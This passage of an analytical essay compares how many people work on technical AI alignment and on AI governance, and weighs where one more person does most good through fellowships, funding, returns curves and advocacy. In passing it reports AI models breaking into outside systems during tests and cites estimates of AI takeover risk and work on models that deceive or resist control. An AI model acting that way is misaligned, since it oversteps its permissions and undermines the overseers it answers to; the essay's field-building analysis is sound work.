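The governance workforce also grows in jumps. The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation all date from 2023 or 2024. Together they account for 85 of the 195 non-technical FTEs at organisations founded after 2022, so a few government decisions produced over two fifths of that growth. Another new agency could add 50 people at once, and a hostile government could remove them just as fast. Government bodies make up a smaller share of the technical count, with the UK institute accounting for 50 of the 243 FTEs at new organisations.

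### Research and governance fellowships

Training programmes show more directly who is about to enter the field. A review of hiring in AI safety, based on documents collected in late April 2026, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. It found about 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and estimated that their graduates numbered in the mid-hundreds. If that means 500, there are four or five research fellows for every governance fellow.

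Both figures are uncertain, since the first comes from the reviewer's unpublished research and the second is a best guess. The categories also overlap, because "research" in this field sometimes includes legal and policy research. MATS (2026), a fellowship programme, advertised its autumn places in alignment, security and governance together. Counting all its fellows as technical would overstate the gap.

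It is even harder to say how many of them will become full-time staff. The MATS autumn programme lasts ten weeks, so each participant adds less than a fifth of a person-year during it. MATS has reported that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work on AI safety, and Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found a similar proportion across several technical and governance programmes. But Clay's judgements of who worked in AI safety were partly subjective, and his data covered only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field may be less likely to do.

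If 80% of 2,250 research fellows took full-time technical jobs, the field would gain 1,800 people in a year, three times its 2025 headcount. At McAleese's 21% growth rate, it would gain only about 126. His list omits many people, and some fellows attend several programmes or return to their degrees. Even so, the fellowships probably produce far more graduates than the organisations he listed can hire.

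The ratio of people in technical research to people in governance could still change quickly. Suppose one fellow in ten finds a full-time job in the area they trained for, and nobody leaves or enters by another route. With 2,250 research fellows and 500 governance fellows a year, technical research would grow from 600 people to 1,275 in three years, and governance from 500 to 650. The ratio would rise from 1.2 to about 2. On this evidence, governance is more neglected than today's count suggests, which is the opposite of what the 71% growth rate implies.

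Governance may rely less on fellowships, however. The reviewer saw signs of demand for experienced political operators and for people who know both policy and the technology. A former Senate aide who joins an AI policy group doesn't need a ten-week course and won't appear in the fellowship figures. But governance jobs often require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. These requirements make it harder for the field to grow quickly, even when many people are interested.

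### Political attention

More attention from politicians could bring many more people into AI governance. Segerie's count of about 40 members of Congress who have discussed AGI or loss of control comes from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, a Washington advocacy group. In mid-2026, the tracker listed 39 members, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats.

Segerie's doubling time of five and a half months may apply only to a recent period. The count grew from a handful of members in early 2023 to 40. If it started at five, it has doubled three times in about 40 months, or once every 13 or 14 months. All 535 members would have discussed the subject by early 2028 if the faster rate continued, or by 2030 at the slower rate.

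Politicians who talk about AGI can also have different concerns in mind. *What Washington Says About AGI*, from January 2026, found only about 20 members of Congress who took it seriously. They included Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, even though their only concern was losing an AI race to China.

Both kinds of concern came up at a House hearing in June 2025. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi warned that China was trying to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes another member, Jill Tokuda, asking whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of such a system. Krishnamoorthi's warning might lead an official to work on chip exports, which doesn't clearly add to catastrophic-risk governance. Work that follows from Tokuda's question, such as testing models for signs that they would resist control, clearly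 does.

The Office of Rep. Min described a later discussion where something similar happened. Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might lead people to engineer their own destruction. Mark Beall, who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress didn't act on national-security concerns. So even an advocacy group that tracks concern about loss of control appeals to competition.

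Attention rose again in September 2026, after several incidents in which AI models got into outside systems during tests. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals as concern grew about developers losing control of their models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He also renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI development.

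Democrats have shown more interest in regulating AI than Republicans have. Rozen reported that Democrats led the September calls for new rules, with fewer Republicans joining them. A NOTUS reporter's database of members' statements showed that most Democrats wanted more guardrails and most Republicans preferred a hands-off approach. The nearly even split in the AI Policy Network's tracker therefore doesn't show equal support for regulation. Because support differs by party, the demand for governance staff could change after an election.

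Even great interest in Congress would directly add few people. If each of the 40 members had an aide who spent a tenth of her time on catastrophic risk, that would add the equivalent of four full-time staff. If all 535 members had such an aide, the total would be about 54, roughly as many as the advocates Green-Lowe counted in the whole country. New agencies, enforcement teams and advocacy groups could add far more, but only if the interest leads to laws or funding.

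Attention also affects k, because an advocate achieves more when officials want to hear from her. Suppose growing concern doubles k for governance but also triples the number of people working on it. The value of one more person then falls by a third, even though the field as a whole gets more done. But if the newcomers take several years to arrive, people who are already qualified can work in the field while k is high and the field is still small.

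New staff may also focus less on catastrophic risk than current staff do. Suppose 500 governance staff spend 80% of their time on catastrophic risk, and another 500 join who spend only 20% of theirs on it. Headcount would double, but headcount adjusted for relevance would rise only 25%, from 400 to 500. The same could happen in technical research, where outsiders already write most of the conference papers on safety. Any forecast should therefore estimate the relevant share of newcomers' work separately.

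### New philanthropic money

The largest new source of money is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In March 2026 it pledged to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. It had given away only $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The pledge includes the first spending from an earlier $25 billion commitment.

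Most of this money seems likely to go to other causes. Fortune (2026) reported that it would support health research and efforts to soften AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, lists four programmes: life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community projects. By October, the foundation had announced more than $125 million for medical and biological datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names 163 local non-profits that will share another $50 million. These grants do not increase the number of people working on alignment research or catastrophic-risk governance.

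The AI resilience programme is the most likely to fund either area. It covers children's use of AI, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Biosecurity grants could limit the damage from catastrophic misuse, but helping a laboratory detect outbreaks doesn't increase the number of people working in either area. For model safety, Taylor mentions independent testing, foundational research and stronger industry standards.

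As an illustration, if the foundation divided the $1 billion equally among the four programmes, and the resilience money equally among its three subjects, model safety would get $83 million. That is 30% of the $276 million that Fox estimated for all alignment spending before adding his margin. At $250,000 per researcher, it would pay for about 330 people for a year, more than half the number McAleese counted in the technical field. A single funder could therefore add as many people to that field as a little over two years of growth at 21% a year.

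Governance would probably get much less. The OpenAI Foundation describes the resilience programme as "supporting practical technical solutions", which suggests that laws and advocacy aren't a priority. But small amounts of money make a bigger difference in governance. A tenth of the $83 million could pay 83 people $100,000 each to write standards, which is more people than Green-Lowe's count of American advocates.

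A foundation that controls an AI company also has a conflict of interest when it funds work on rules for that company. Rozen reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in September 2026, so its foundation may be willing to support such policies. A group that wants stricter rules than OpenAI does should probably look for another donor.

OpenAI's grants for policy research are tiny by comparison and cover a wide range of subjects. In August 2026 it promised $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, to 14 projects on economic opportunity and social resilience. Some of them will study AI safety. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) describes one of the 14 projects, which will use AI to analyse how well South Korea's National Assembly oversees the government and has no obvious connection to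 catastrophic risk. More than 400 people and organisations applied, so many are willing to do AI policy research. But if most of the money is for jobs, public services and democratic accountability, many of the newcomers will work on those subjects, and the number working on catastrophic risk may hardly change.

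## What a low headcount says about the value of one more person

Suppose governance has fewer people than technical alignment, even after excluding irrelevant work and including those expected to join. We can infer from this that one more person would do more good in governance only if returns diminish from the first person on. Under the logarithmic rule, one more person adds k/R to an area of R people, and so adds ten times as much to an area of ten as to an area of 100. That is hard to believe if the ten have no methods to copy, nobody to learn from and no organisation to join.

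### Why the first people may achieve little

In *A cause can be too neglected*, the animal-welfare writer saulius (2020) says he used to count it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on fish sold as bait or rodents fed to pet snakes, but came to see it as a disadvantage too. The first people to take up a problem have to build knowledge from scratch, start an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, and win support for a cause donors have never heard of. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, guesses that in most areas the first $10,000 goes on setting priorities, organising, or projects that later turn out to be poor choices.

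Organisations have the same problem while they are small. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that a charity's fifth employee can easily achieve more than its fourth. Someone working alone has to do the research, accounts and fundraising, while five people can divide these jobs. Registering a charity takes about as long whether it has one person or fifty. An idea also seems less strange when 1,000 people support it than when ten do, so each supporter makes the next easier to win.

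Technical research as a whole could be well past this stage while the many groups of five or fewer people on McAleese's list are still too small to be efficient. Joining one of them as the fifth employee might do more good than founding a sixty-eighth organisation.

Advocacy often needs a coalition of a minimum size. Suppose a committee chair will consider a bill only if ten organisations endorse it. Four have done so, and ten others are still deciding. One more endorsement makes the difference only if exactly five of those ten join. The probability of that is 2.6% if each has a 20% chance of joining and 25% if each has a 50% chance, so the extra endorsement is worth almost ten times as much in the second case. If each has an 80% chance, the probability falls back to 2.6%, because the coalition will very probably reach ten without the extra endorsement.

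### An S-shaped curve

A simple formula with increasing returns at the start and diminishing returns later is

progress = R² / (R² + K²)

where R is the number of people and K is the number who would solve half of the problem. The value of one more person is the slope of this curve:

marginal value = 2RK² / (R² + K²)²

It rises until R reaches K/√3, or about 0.58K, and falls after that. With K = 500, it peaks near 289 people.

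| People already in the area | Share of the problem solved | Added by one more person (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.008 |
| 50 | 1.0% | 0.039 |
| 100 | 3.8% | 0.074 |
| 289 | 25% | 0.130 |
| 600 | 59% | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.032 |
| 2,000 | 94% | 0.006 |

On this curve, one more person adds slightly less to an area of 100 people than to an area of 600. Under logarithmic returns, she would add six times as much to the smaller area. With McAleese's 2022 totals of 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff, logarithmic returns favour governance by three to one, while this curve favours technical research by almost 1.8 to one.

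The smaller area can be the better choice for a funder who can add many people at once. Adding 200 people to an area of 100 raises the share of the problem solved from 4% to 26%, a gain of about 23 points, while adding them to an area of 600 gains only 13 points. A large grant gives the smaller area an advantage here because it pays for the whole set-up stage, whereas under logarithmic returns it would reduce the advantage that area already had. Individuals can get the same result if they coordinate, so each of the 200 might sensibly join if she is confident that the other 199 will.

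All this depends on K, and 500 is an invented figure.

| K | Headcount at the peak | Added to an area of 100 (points) | Added to an area of 600 (points) | Where one more person does more good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 | 0.50 | 0.009 | Area of 100, by 57 to 1 |
| 500 | 289 | 0.074 | 0.081 | Area of 600, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 1,155 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Area of 600, by 5 to 1 |

The ratio of 57 should not be taken literally, because the value this formula gives falls much faster than the logarithmic one once an area is well past its peak. But the table shows that the same two headcounts can support opposite advice.

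80,000 Hours thinks that problem areas have increasing returns only at a very small scale, if at all, and that such returns are more common within organisations. One reason is that even a failed early project is useful if it shows others what not to try. If this is right, K is small and both areas are past the peak. Technical research would be past the peak for any K below about 310, even on the strict adjusted headcount of about 180 people.

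The philosopher Will MacAskill, whom saulius quotes, thinks returns follow an S-curve. He argued that people who had never discussed AI risk wouldn't know what to do about it at first, but that by 2020 the field already had the infrastructure it needed. A commenter disagreed in 2021, writing that nobody was yet building anything like dangerous AI, so research papers only led to more research papers. That objection is much weaker now that researchers can study deception in existing models. Another commenter raised a more worrying possibility about causes in general, that the curve stays almost flat until investment is enormous. If alignment is like that, K could be in the tens of thousands, and 600 people would be hardly closer to useful results than 100.

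### Objections to neglectedness, and the replies

One reply to saulius correctly pointed out that the ITN formula already covers increasing returns, through tractability. In the example with K = 500, a 1% increase in staff means one more person in the area of 100 and six more in the area of 600. That increase solves 0.074% of the problem in the smaller area and 0.48% in the larger one. The larger area is about 6.5 times as tractable and a sixth as neglected, which again leaves it slightly ahead. saulius agreed, but he was writing for people who use the framework casually, and he found it easier to assess a new cause by thinking directly about what he could achieve. Anyone who gives both areas the same tractability score and lets the headcount decide has assumed logarithmic returns, perhaps without noticing.

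#### Problems that pay off only at the end

*Against neglectedness* argues more broadly that some problems yield almost nothing until the last piece is in place. One of its examples is AI that becomes dangerous if its programming is even slightly wrong. If a solution takes a fixed amount of work, somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so every hour contributes equally and a low headcount is no reason to join.

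This argument assumes the work will be finished. Nobody knows how much work alignment needs or how long there is to do it, and averaging over the possible amounts of work can make returns diminish again. The argument also fits some governance goals better than others. A treaty limiting the training of dangerous systems might be worth little until every major developer's country has joined, whereas a law requiring incident reports is worth something even if lobbyists have weakened it.

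Some commenters defended neglectedness by arguing that in a crowded area somebody else would probably have done the same work. The essay's author replied that this depends on what share of the available work people are already doing, not on how many people are doing it. A newcomer is harder to replace in an area with 600 people and useful work for 1,800 than in one with 100 people and useful work for 200. Alignment may well have more useful work left than governance, but we can't tell that from a headcount.

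*Neglectedness is overrated* argues that extra support can speed up change when a movement is already large. This applies best to public campaigns for AI regulation. Someone who avoided them because they were popular might miss the moment when a few more supporters would get a bill onto the agenda.

#### What other funders may know

Low funding can also be a sign that an area is less promising. Suppose that all donors have the same values, know all the facts and give wherever the next dollar does the most good. They would move money between the two areas until the next dollar did equal good in both. If technical research then had $100 million and governance had $20 million, logarithmic returns would imply that k was five times as high for technical research. A new donor would do no more good by choosing the smaller area. An area these donors left unfunded would be a worse choice than either.

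Real donors are less alike and less well informed, but some of them know things a newcomer doesn't. If she believes k is equal in both areas but sees five times as much money in technical research, she should suspect that she has overrated governance. Halving her estimate of k for governance would cut its advantage from a factor of 5 to 2.5.

It matters why an area has little money. AI companies' spending on alignment reflects their own interests, so it is not evidence that k is higher for alignment. To the extent that this spending explains why alignment has more money than governance, governance's low funding is still a good reason to favour it.

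Philanthropists' choices are harder to interpret. The 2026 review of hiring in AI safety estimated that one foundation, Coefficient Giving, probably provides well over half of philanthropic money for the field. Its staff share many of the goals of the donors who might follow them, so their refusal to fund an advocacy group could be a bad sign. But the review also reported that constraints on the foundation's positioning lead it to avoid whole categories of project. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and they leave promising projects in both areas unfunded because they don't have time to consider them. A donor can ask a rejected group what reason the funder gave.

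### Junior researchers and senior ones

A headcount gives every person equal weight, but a field can have too many beginners and too few people to teach them. The hiring review found this in technical research, as did John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, even when they have money to hire more people.

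Training places are highly competitive. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years. The hiring review found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Universities could supply other mentors, but Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that academia "is not hurting for students".

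Suppose a field has 60 senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors, and 400 juniors want those 240 places. Adding either one junior or one senior researcher would raise the headcount from 460 to 461. But the added junior can get a place only by displacing someone else, and if she is 5% better than that person, the field gains a twentieth of a junior researcher. The added senior researcher does her own work and also opens four places.

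A less extreme model gives a similar answer. A member of 80,000 Hours replied to *Against neglectedness* that one could measure a cause's effective resources by multiplying the square root of its funding by the square root of its talent. The same form can be used for S senior and J junior researchers:

output = √(S × J)

With 60 seniors and 400 juniors, one more senior adds 1.29 units, nearly seven times the 0.19 that one more junior adds.

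Recruiting juniors is still worthwhile if they learn to supervise others before dangerous systems arrive. But AI may remove the jobs in which juniors learn. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They found that experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept.

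A newcomer with the right background can avoid this queue by becoming a research manager. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, and notes that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers. Managers are scarce because most people who want to reduce AI risk prefer to do research themselves, so the shortage is not a sign that managers achieve little.

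There is much less evidence about governance. Teichman did fewer interviews on it, and the hiring reviewer found almost no public information about what governance organisations need. Teichman's interviewees reported that many candidates with strong technical skills don't know which agencies exist or how a regulation gets made, and can't learn most of this by reading. At least a few governance fellowships didn't fill all their places, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

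A newcomer to governance can learn how a legislature works from a committee aide who has never heard of alignment. Governance therefore relies less than technical research on its own senior people to train newcomers, so the shortage of mentors probably reduces a beginner's value more in technical research.

### When one more advocate does harm

In practice, one more person can make things worse, a possibility the curves above leave out. Suppose that an advocate meets 50 officials a year and that each meeting that goes well is worth one unit of progress. One meeting in 20 goes badly, and the official then refuses 20 later meetings with other people about the same subject. The advocate gains 47.5 units a year, and her colleagues lose 50. If only one meeting in 50 went badly, she would gain 49 and they would lose 20.

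Microsoft has 63 AI lobbyists and can send a different one to its next meeting with an official, but that official may have met only one person from a small field. 80,000 Hours' *New article* (2018) warns that the first people to work on a neglected problem have a disproportionate influence on its reputation, on whether others join, and on early decisions that are hard to reverse. A good early advocate can have an unusually large influence for the same reasons. The choice of person therefore matters more in a very small field, and a low headcount is a poor reason to send someone who isn't ready.

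The danger varies between fields. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* describes global health as relatively safe, because it is large, has an established reputation and can often measure its successes, and lists work on extinction risk, including policy for transformative AI, among the riskier fields. A governance grantmaker told the hiring reviewer that feedback in policy work is weak and slow, so even experienced advocates learn little about which of their actions helped and often disagree about it. An advocate who is doing harm may therefore never find out.

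Even a polite advocate can do harm. *Counterproductive altruism* points out that an effort can prevent a better one or make it less effective. For example, an advocate who helps pass a weak federal law might leave legislators with little interest in a stronger one. *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* includes the risk of making a dangerous technology seem exciting. A briefing on what advanced AI could do might persuade an official that his country should build it first.

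Technical researchers can also do harm. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) includes the concern that policy will depend on how tractable alignment looks. A result that makes the problem seem nearly solved could weaken the case for regulation. Schmied also quotes Karnofsky, who says he has heard many stories of people who do great safety work but annoy the wrong person. Karnofsky still works on AI safety and thinks it does a lot of good, but he thinks his own effect is only slightly more likely than not to be positive.

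The risk of doing poor work is a stronger reason for caution in advocacy than in most technical research, because officials may remember a bad meeting for years, while other researchers can usually ignore a poor alignment paper. A new advocate can reduce this risk by working at first with someone officials already trust.

### How to tell whether an area is past the set-up stage

The following questions help decide whether a low headcount is a reason to join. They work better when asked about a specific kind of work in a specific place than about "governance" or "alignment" as a whole.

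1. **Is there an obvious first project?** A newcomer to technical research can choose from about 70 existing agendas, and someone drafting a state AI law can start from SB 53. If the first year would go on deciding what to do, the area is still at the set-up stage.

2. **Can she borrow methods and contacts from another field?** Alignment researchers use the tools of machine learning, and an advocate may bring contacts from a previous job in Congress. Borrowing like this shortens the set-up stage. It helps less with a mathematical theory of agency or a system for verifying an AI treaty.

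3. **Who would supervise her, and whom would she displace?** If there are many applicants for each place, the field has enough beginners, however small its headcount.

4. **Is there an organisation that could hire her?** It should have someone to handle money and administration. Otherwise much of her time will go on fixed costs.

5. **Are results getting cheaper or more expensive?** 80,000 Hours supported its argument about small charities with the example of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income. The team had only five people, and its cost per new member was falling. An advocacy group could compare its cost per useful meeting over several years, after allowing for changes in public interest.

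6. **Does the work need a minimum size?** If a coalition needs ten members and has two, one more member is useful mainly if others will follow.

7. **Is the new money or staff part of a plan?** A comment under *Returns functions and funding gaps* distinguishes unexpected money within a year, which probably brings diminishing returns, from growth that a charity has planned for, which may bring increasing ones. A donor who promises three years of funding in advance may therefore achieve more than one who gives the same total as a surprise.

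8. **Why have others stayed away?** Low pay, low prestige or a funder's positioning can leave good opportunities open. If well-informed people looked closely and decided against the work, that is a reason to doubt it.

9. **What happens if she does the job badly?** If she could close doors for other people, she needs experience or close supervision before she starts.

By these tests, technical research is probably past the set-up stage, though beginners may have to wait for mentors. Governance research in Washington, London and Brussels is probably past it too. For both, k/R is a reasonable starting point, but it is a poor guide to advocacy in a capital where nobody has yet raised the subject, because the first advocate there might achieve almost nothing alone and much more with two experienced colleagues.

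## Finding the least-staffed work within governance

Someone who correctly judges that governance is neglected could still join the most crowded part of it, because some governance tasks have far more people than others. Green-Lowe counted 3.6 governance researchers for every advocate in the United States, whereas McAleese's totals for technical and non-technical work in 2025 differ by a factor of only 1.2.

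### Listing the tasks

One way to find gaps is to list every task between the first idea for a policy and its enforcement, count the people who do each one, and find out why nobody does some of them. *A map to navigate AI governance*, a post on the EA Forum, lays out such a chain of steps. A co-author later found that someone else had independently come up with almost exactly the same steps.

For example, before a law can require outside audits of the most powerful AI models, researchers have to show that companies' own tests aren't enough and choose a design for the audits. Someone then has to write the bill, find legislators to sponsor it, and defend it against amendments. Once it passes, an agency has to write detailed rules, auditors have to learn the work, and inspectors have to catch companies that cheat. Most of the people outside government need grants, so grantmakers affect nearly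 every step.

The table below gives rough counts for some of these tasks. The American figures are Green-Lowe's, the French and United Nations figures are Segerie's guesses, and the number of grantmakers comes from the 2026 review of hiring. The European figure is from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

| Task | Where | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Studying and designing policies | United States | about 200 people |
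| Meeting officials and campaigning | United States | about 56 people |
| Meeting officials and journalists | France | about 5 people |
| Engaging with the United Nations | Worldwide | fewer than 5 organisations, part-time |
| AI safety work at the European AI Office | European Union | 40 people |
| Choosing which projects to fund | Worldwide | 30 to 60 people, who also fund technical work |

A task with few people matters most if it is also the step most likely to fail. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of getting a good design, an 80% chance of a usable text, a 10% chance of passing and a 50% chance of proper enforcement. Its overall chance of success is 3.6%. Raising the chance of passing by ten percentage points would double that to 7.2%, while the same increase would bring it to only 4.3% for enforcement and 4.1% for drafting. But one person may find it much easier to improve a draft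 than to change the odds in Congress, so she has to consider both how likely a step is to fail and how much she could improve it.

The reason a task has few or no people working on it matters as much as the number. A newcomer can't do much if no known method works or if no official would use the result. Sometimes a task only looks unstaffed, because civil servants or company lawyers already do it under another name.

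### The case for more advocates

Advocacy is the task that people most often describe as under-staffed. Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a seven-post series, argues that the field has done enough general research and should move people and money into advocacy. Green-Lowe thinks the central problem is that AI companies get most of the profit from releasing a model early but bear only part of the cost if it does harm. He argues that researchers already understand this problem and that solving it takes political work. Good ideas rarely reach Congress without help, and he estimates that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

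He also thinks there is little time. In May 2025 he calculated that even a bill with massive support would probably not lead to working regulations before October 2027, because Congress has to pass it and then an agency has to hire staff, write the rules and give companies time to comply. No bill had that much support, so he did not expect rules to change companies' behaviour until around 2030.

Segerie made a similar case in July 2026, drawing on his experience in Europe. He argues that governments and companies aren't using measures that researchers worked out long ago. For example, he says no country requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. He also cites Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would deal with most of the risk from misaligned AI. Segerie says companies haven't even taken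 these easy steps. A commenter recalled that Shlegeris meant AI at roughly human level, and Segerie agrees that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums haven't begun to consider the risk. Of the 40 or so members of Congress who have discussed the subject, he counts only about three who have gone much further, and his examples are senators who introduced bills.

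Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In Segerie's updated summary, Greenblatt puts the risk at about 45% if companies and governments carry on roughly as they do now, and at 19% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement. Segerie originally gave the second figure as 7%, but Greenblatt replied that he now expected a much smaller reduction. These estimates support the view that governance is important, but they don't show what one more advocate would add, and part of the reduction depends on technical researchers making good use of the extra time.

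Under logarithmic returns, the right balance between the two kinds of work depends on the value of k for each. If A people do advocacy and R do research, moving one person from research to advocacy gains about kA/A and loses about kR/R. The gain and loss are equal when

A / R = kA / kR

At the present ratio, moving someone from research into advocacy is worthwhile unless k is at least 3.6 times as high for research as for advocacy. Segerie would prefer one advocate per researcher, or perhaps three, which amounts to believing that k is the same for both, or three times as high for advocacy.

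The formula assumes the person would be equally good at either job. Green-Lowe concedes that most people with a deep understanding of catastrophic risk are computer scientists or philosophers, with little political experience. Segerie has seen technical people do well in advocacy when they work beside colleagues who know the institutions. Advocacy groups can also hire experienced political staff from outside the field, but these people often have families and mortgages and won't leave a secure job for a one-year grant. Green-Lowe therefore recommends multi-year funding and professional recruiters, who charge about 20% of a new employee's salary.

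### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe's own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, ran out of money and closed in 2025. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers and endorsed about a dozen bills, and three offices accepted the Center's edits to draft legislation. The Center also wrote a model law that would have required developers of advanced AI to get a licence and pass independent evaluations.

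Nobody knows how much difference this made. Congress has 535 members, so the centre averaged less than one meeting per office over two years, and one meeting seldom changes anyone's mind. Segerie cites an experiment with ten-minute doorstep conversations, which he considers one of the most persuasive formats. They shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

A former employee who looked into the closure suggested three reasons: the centre may not have been very effective, funders may set too high a standard for advocacy groups, and the funding system may favour research. People who knew the funders thought the centre's own failings mattered most. It had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two members of its founding team early. None of them thought it had done more harm than good.

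The closure is therefore weak evidence that funders reject advocacy in general. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had supported the centre and several similar groups, and Coefficient Giving had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another Washington advocacy group.

American tax law is a clearer obstacle. Donors can't deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) non-profits, which can lobby freely, and many foundations can't give to them at all. The former employee guessed that direct advocacy gets about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million a year, though the share could be from 1% to 15%. An individual who doesn't need the tax deduction can support groups that many large funders can't.

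As far as the former employee knew, the closure also left no advocacy group developing a law strict enough to reduce the risk substantially. Green-Lowe hadn't expected Congress to pass such a law soon. He mainly wanted a text ready for when a crisis made legislators willing to act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have since introduced a bill that would require developers to test their most advanced systems for loss of control before deploying them, so at least a few legislators might use this kind of work.

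### Replies to the case for advocacy

One reply is that nobody knows which policies would help. In 2021 Muehlhauser thought there was no consensus even on whether to speed AI up or slow it down, but by 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. Green-Lowe thinks even this is too cautious. He wants AI companies to get a second opinion, for example from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before they deploy a billion-dollar model. He estimates that the centre's proposals would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion, less than 1% of the industry's 2025 revenue.

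More research is useful if it could change which policy an advocate supports. It probably wouldn't change advocates' views on whistleblower protection or incident reporting, but it might change their views on a licensing system or an international project to build advanced AI. Segerie, who thinks political will is the main constraint, would still fund research that might prove his strategy wrong. This is a reason to study a few disputed policies, but it gives little reason to produce another general survey of options.

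Advocacy could also make AI safety a partisan issue. Advocates worked closely with the Biden administration, and a reader of Green-Lowe's posts blamed this for lasting Republican opposition to a subject that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe attributed the opposition mostly to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject Biden's policies. Republican staffers he met in 2025 were still open to reducing catastrophic risk. But he agreed that pushing for an executive order had been careless, and he recommends endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties.

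A failed campaign may also discourage later ones. After the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, legislators elsewhere might have concluded that the case for safety rules was weak. Green-Lowe replies that companies will fight a serious bill whenever somebody introduces it, so waiting doesn't avoid the fight. California's adoption of SB 53 a year after the veto supports him, though SB 53 was a milder law.

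Early rules could also be bad ones. The policy writer Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but prefers light regulation, because he expects the government to act incompetently and then be unable to reverse its mistakes. Segerie thinks they disagree mainly because Ball considers catastrophe much less likely. Bad rules are a real danger because Congress rarely repeals a whole law. Legislators can reduce this danger by giving a law an expiry date or letting an agency update its technical thresholds. If a law has an expiry date, however, advocates have to win the vote again to keep it.

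A think tank that starts campaigning may lose its access to officials. Segerie takes this risk seriously because international institutions invite his own group partly for its technical reputation. He answers that a mature field has some organisations that advise quietly and others that campaign. That risk is a good reason to fund new advocacy groups and let established research institutes keep their present role, but a weak reason to keep the number of advocates low.

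### Turning ideas into legal text

Governance researchers who don't want to lobby could write the documents that advocates need. In 2025 Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail to use. In 2020, for example, GovAI proposed that AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits with the rest of humanity, but nobody had written the clause for a company's charter. Green-Lowe's centre supported compulsory insurance for AI developers but never settled how much cover they should buy or what it should exclude.

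Drafting a bill can expose problems that a policy paper misses. When the centre wrote its model law, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new office. The centre's staff learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an obvious candidate, didn't regulate companies and had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules. They concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. A useful bill can be as short as three pages, and congressional lawyers will correct its format.

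An undrafted idea isn't always a gap, though. One reader argued that a healthy field should propose many more policies than it drafts, because some prove impractical or harmful and a few are far better than the rest. If so, drafting all eleven would be a mistake. Some subjects also had plenty of drafts already. Green-Lowe pointed to three bills in Congress on transparency. A researcher should probably begin with a policy that a legislator or company has shown some interest in, and ask what is missing.

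### Enforcing the European rules

New laws also create jobs. Since 2 August 2026 the European AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, access the models, and order changes that reduce risk. It can also fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An evaluator at the AI Office may therefore be able to make a company fix a dangerous model, rather than just warn it as an evaluator at a non-profit can.

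The total of 140 staff is a poor measure of how many people work on enforcement, because the office has other work too. The OECD notes that it also represents the European Commission in international discussions of AI, and the Commission lists a unit for excellence in AI and robotics among the office's six units. The 40 people who work on AI safety are a better measure, though some of them may have other duties. McAleese's figure of 50 full-time equivalents is close to 40, which supports counting most of these people as working on catastrophic-risk governance.

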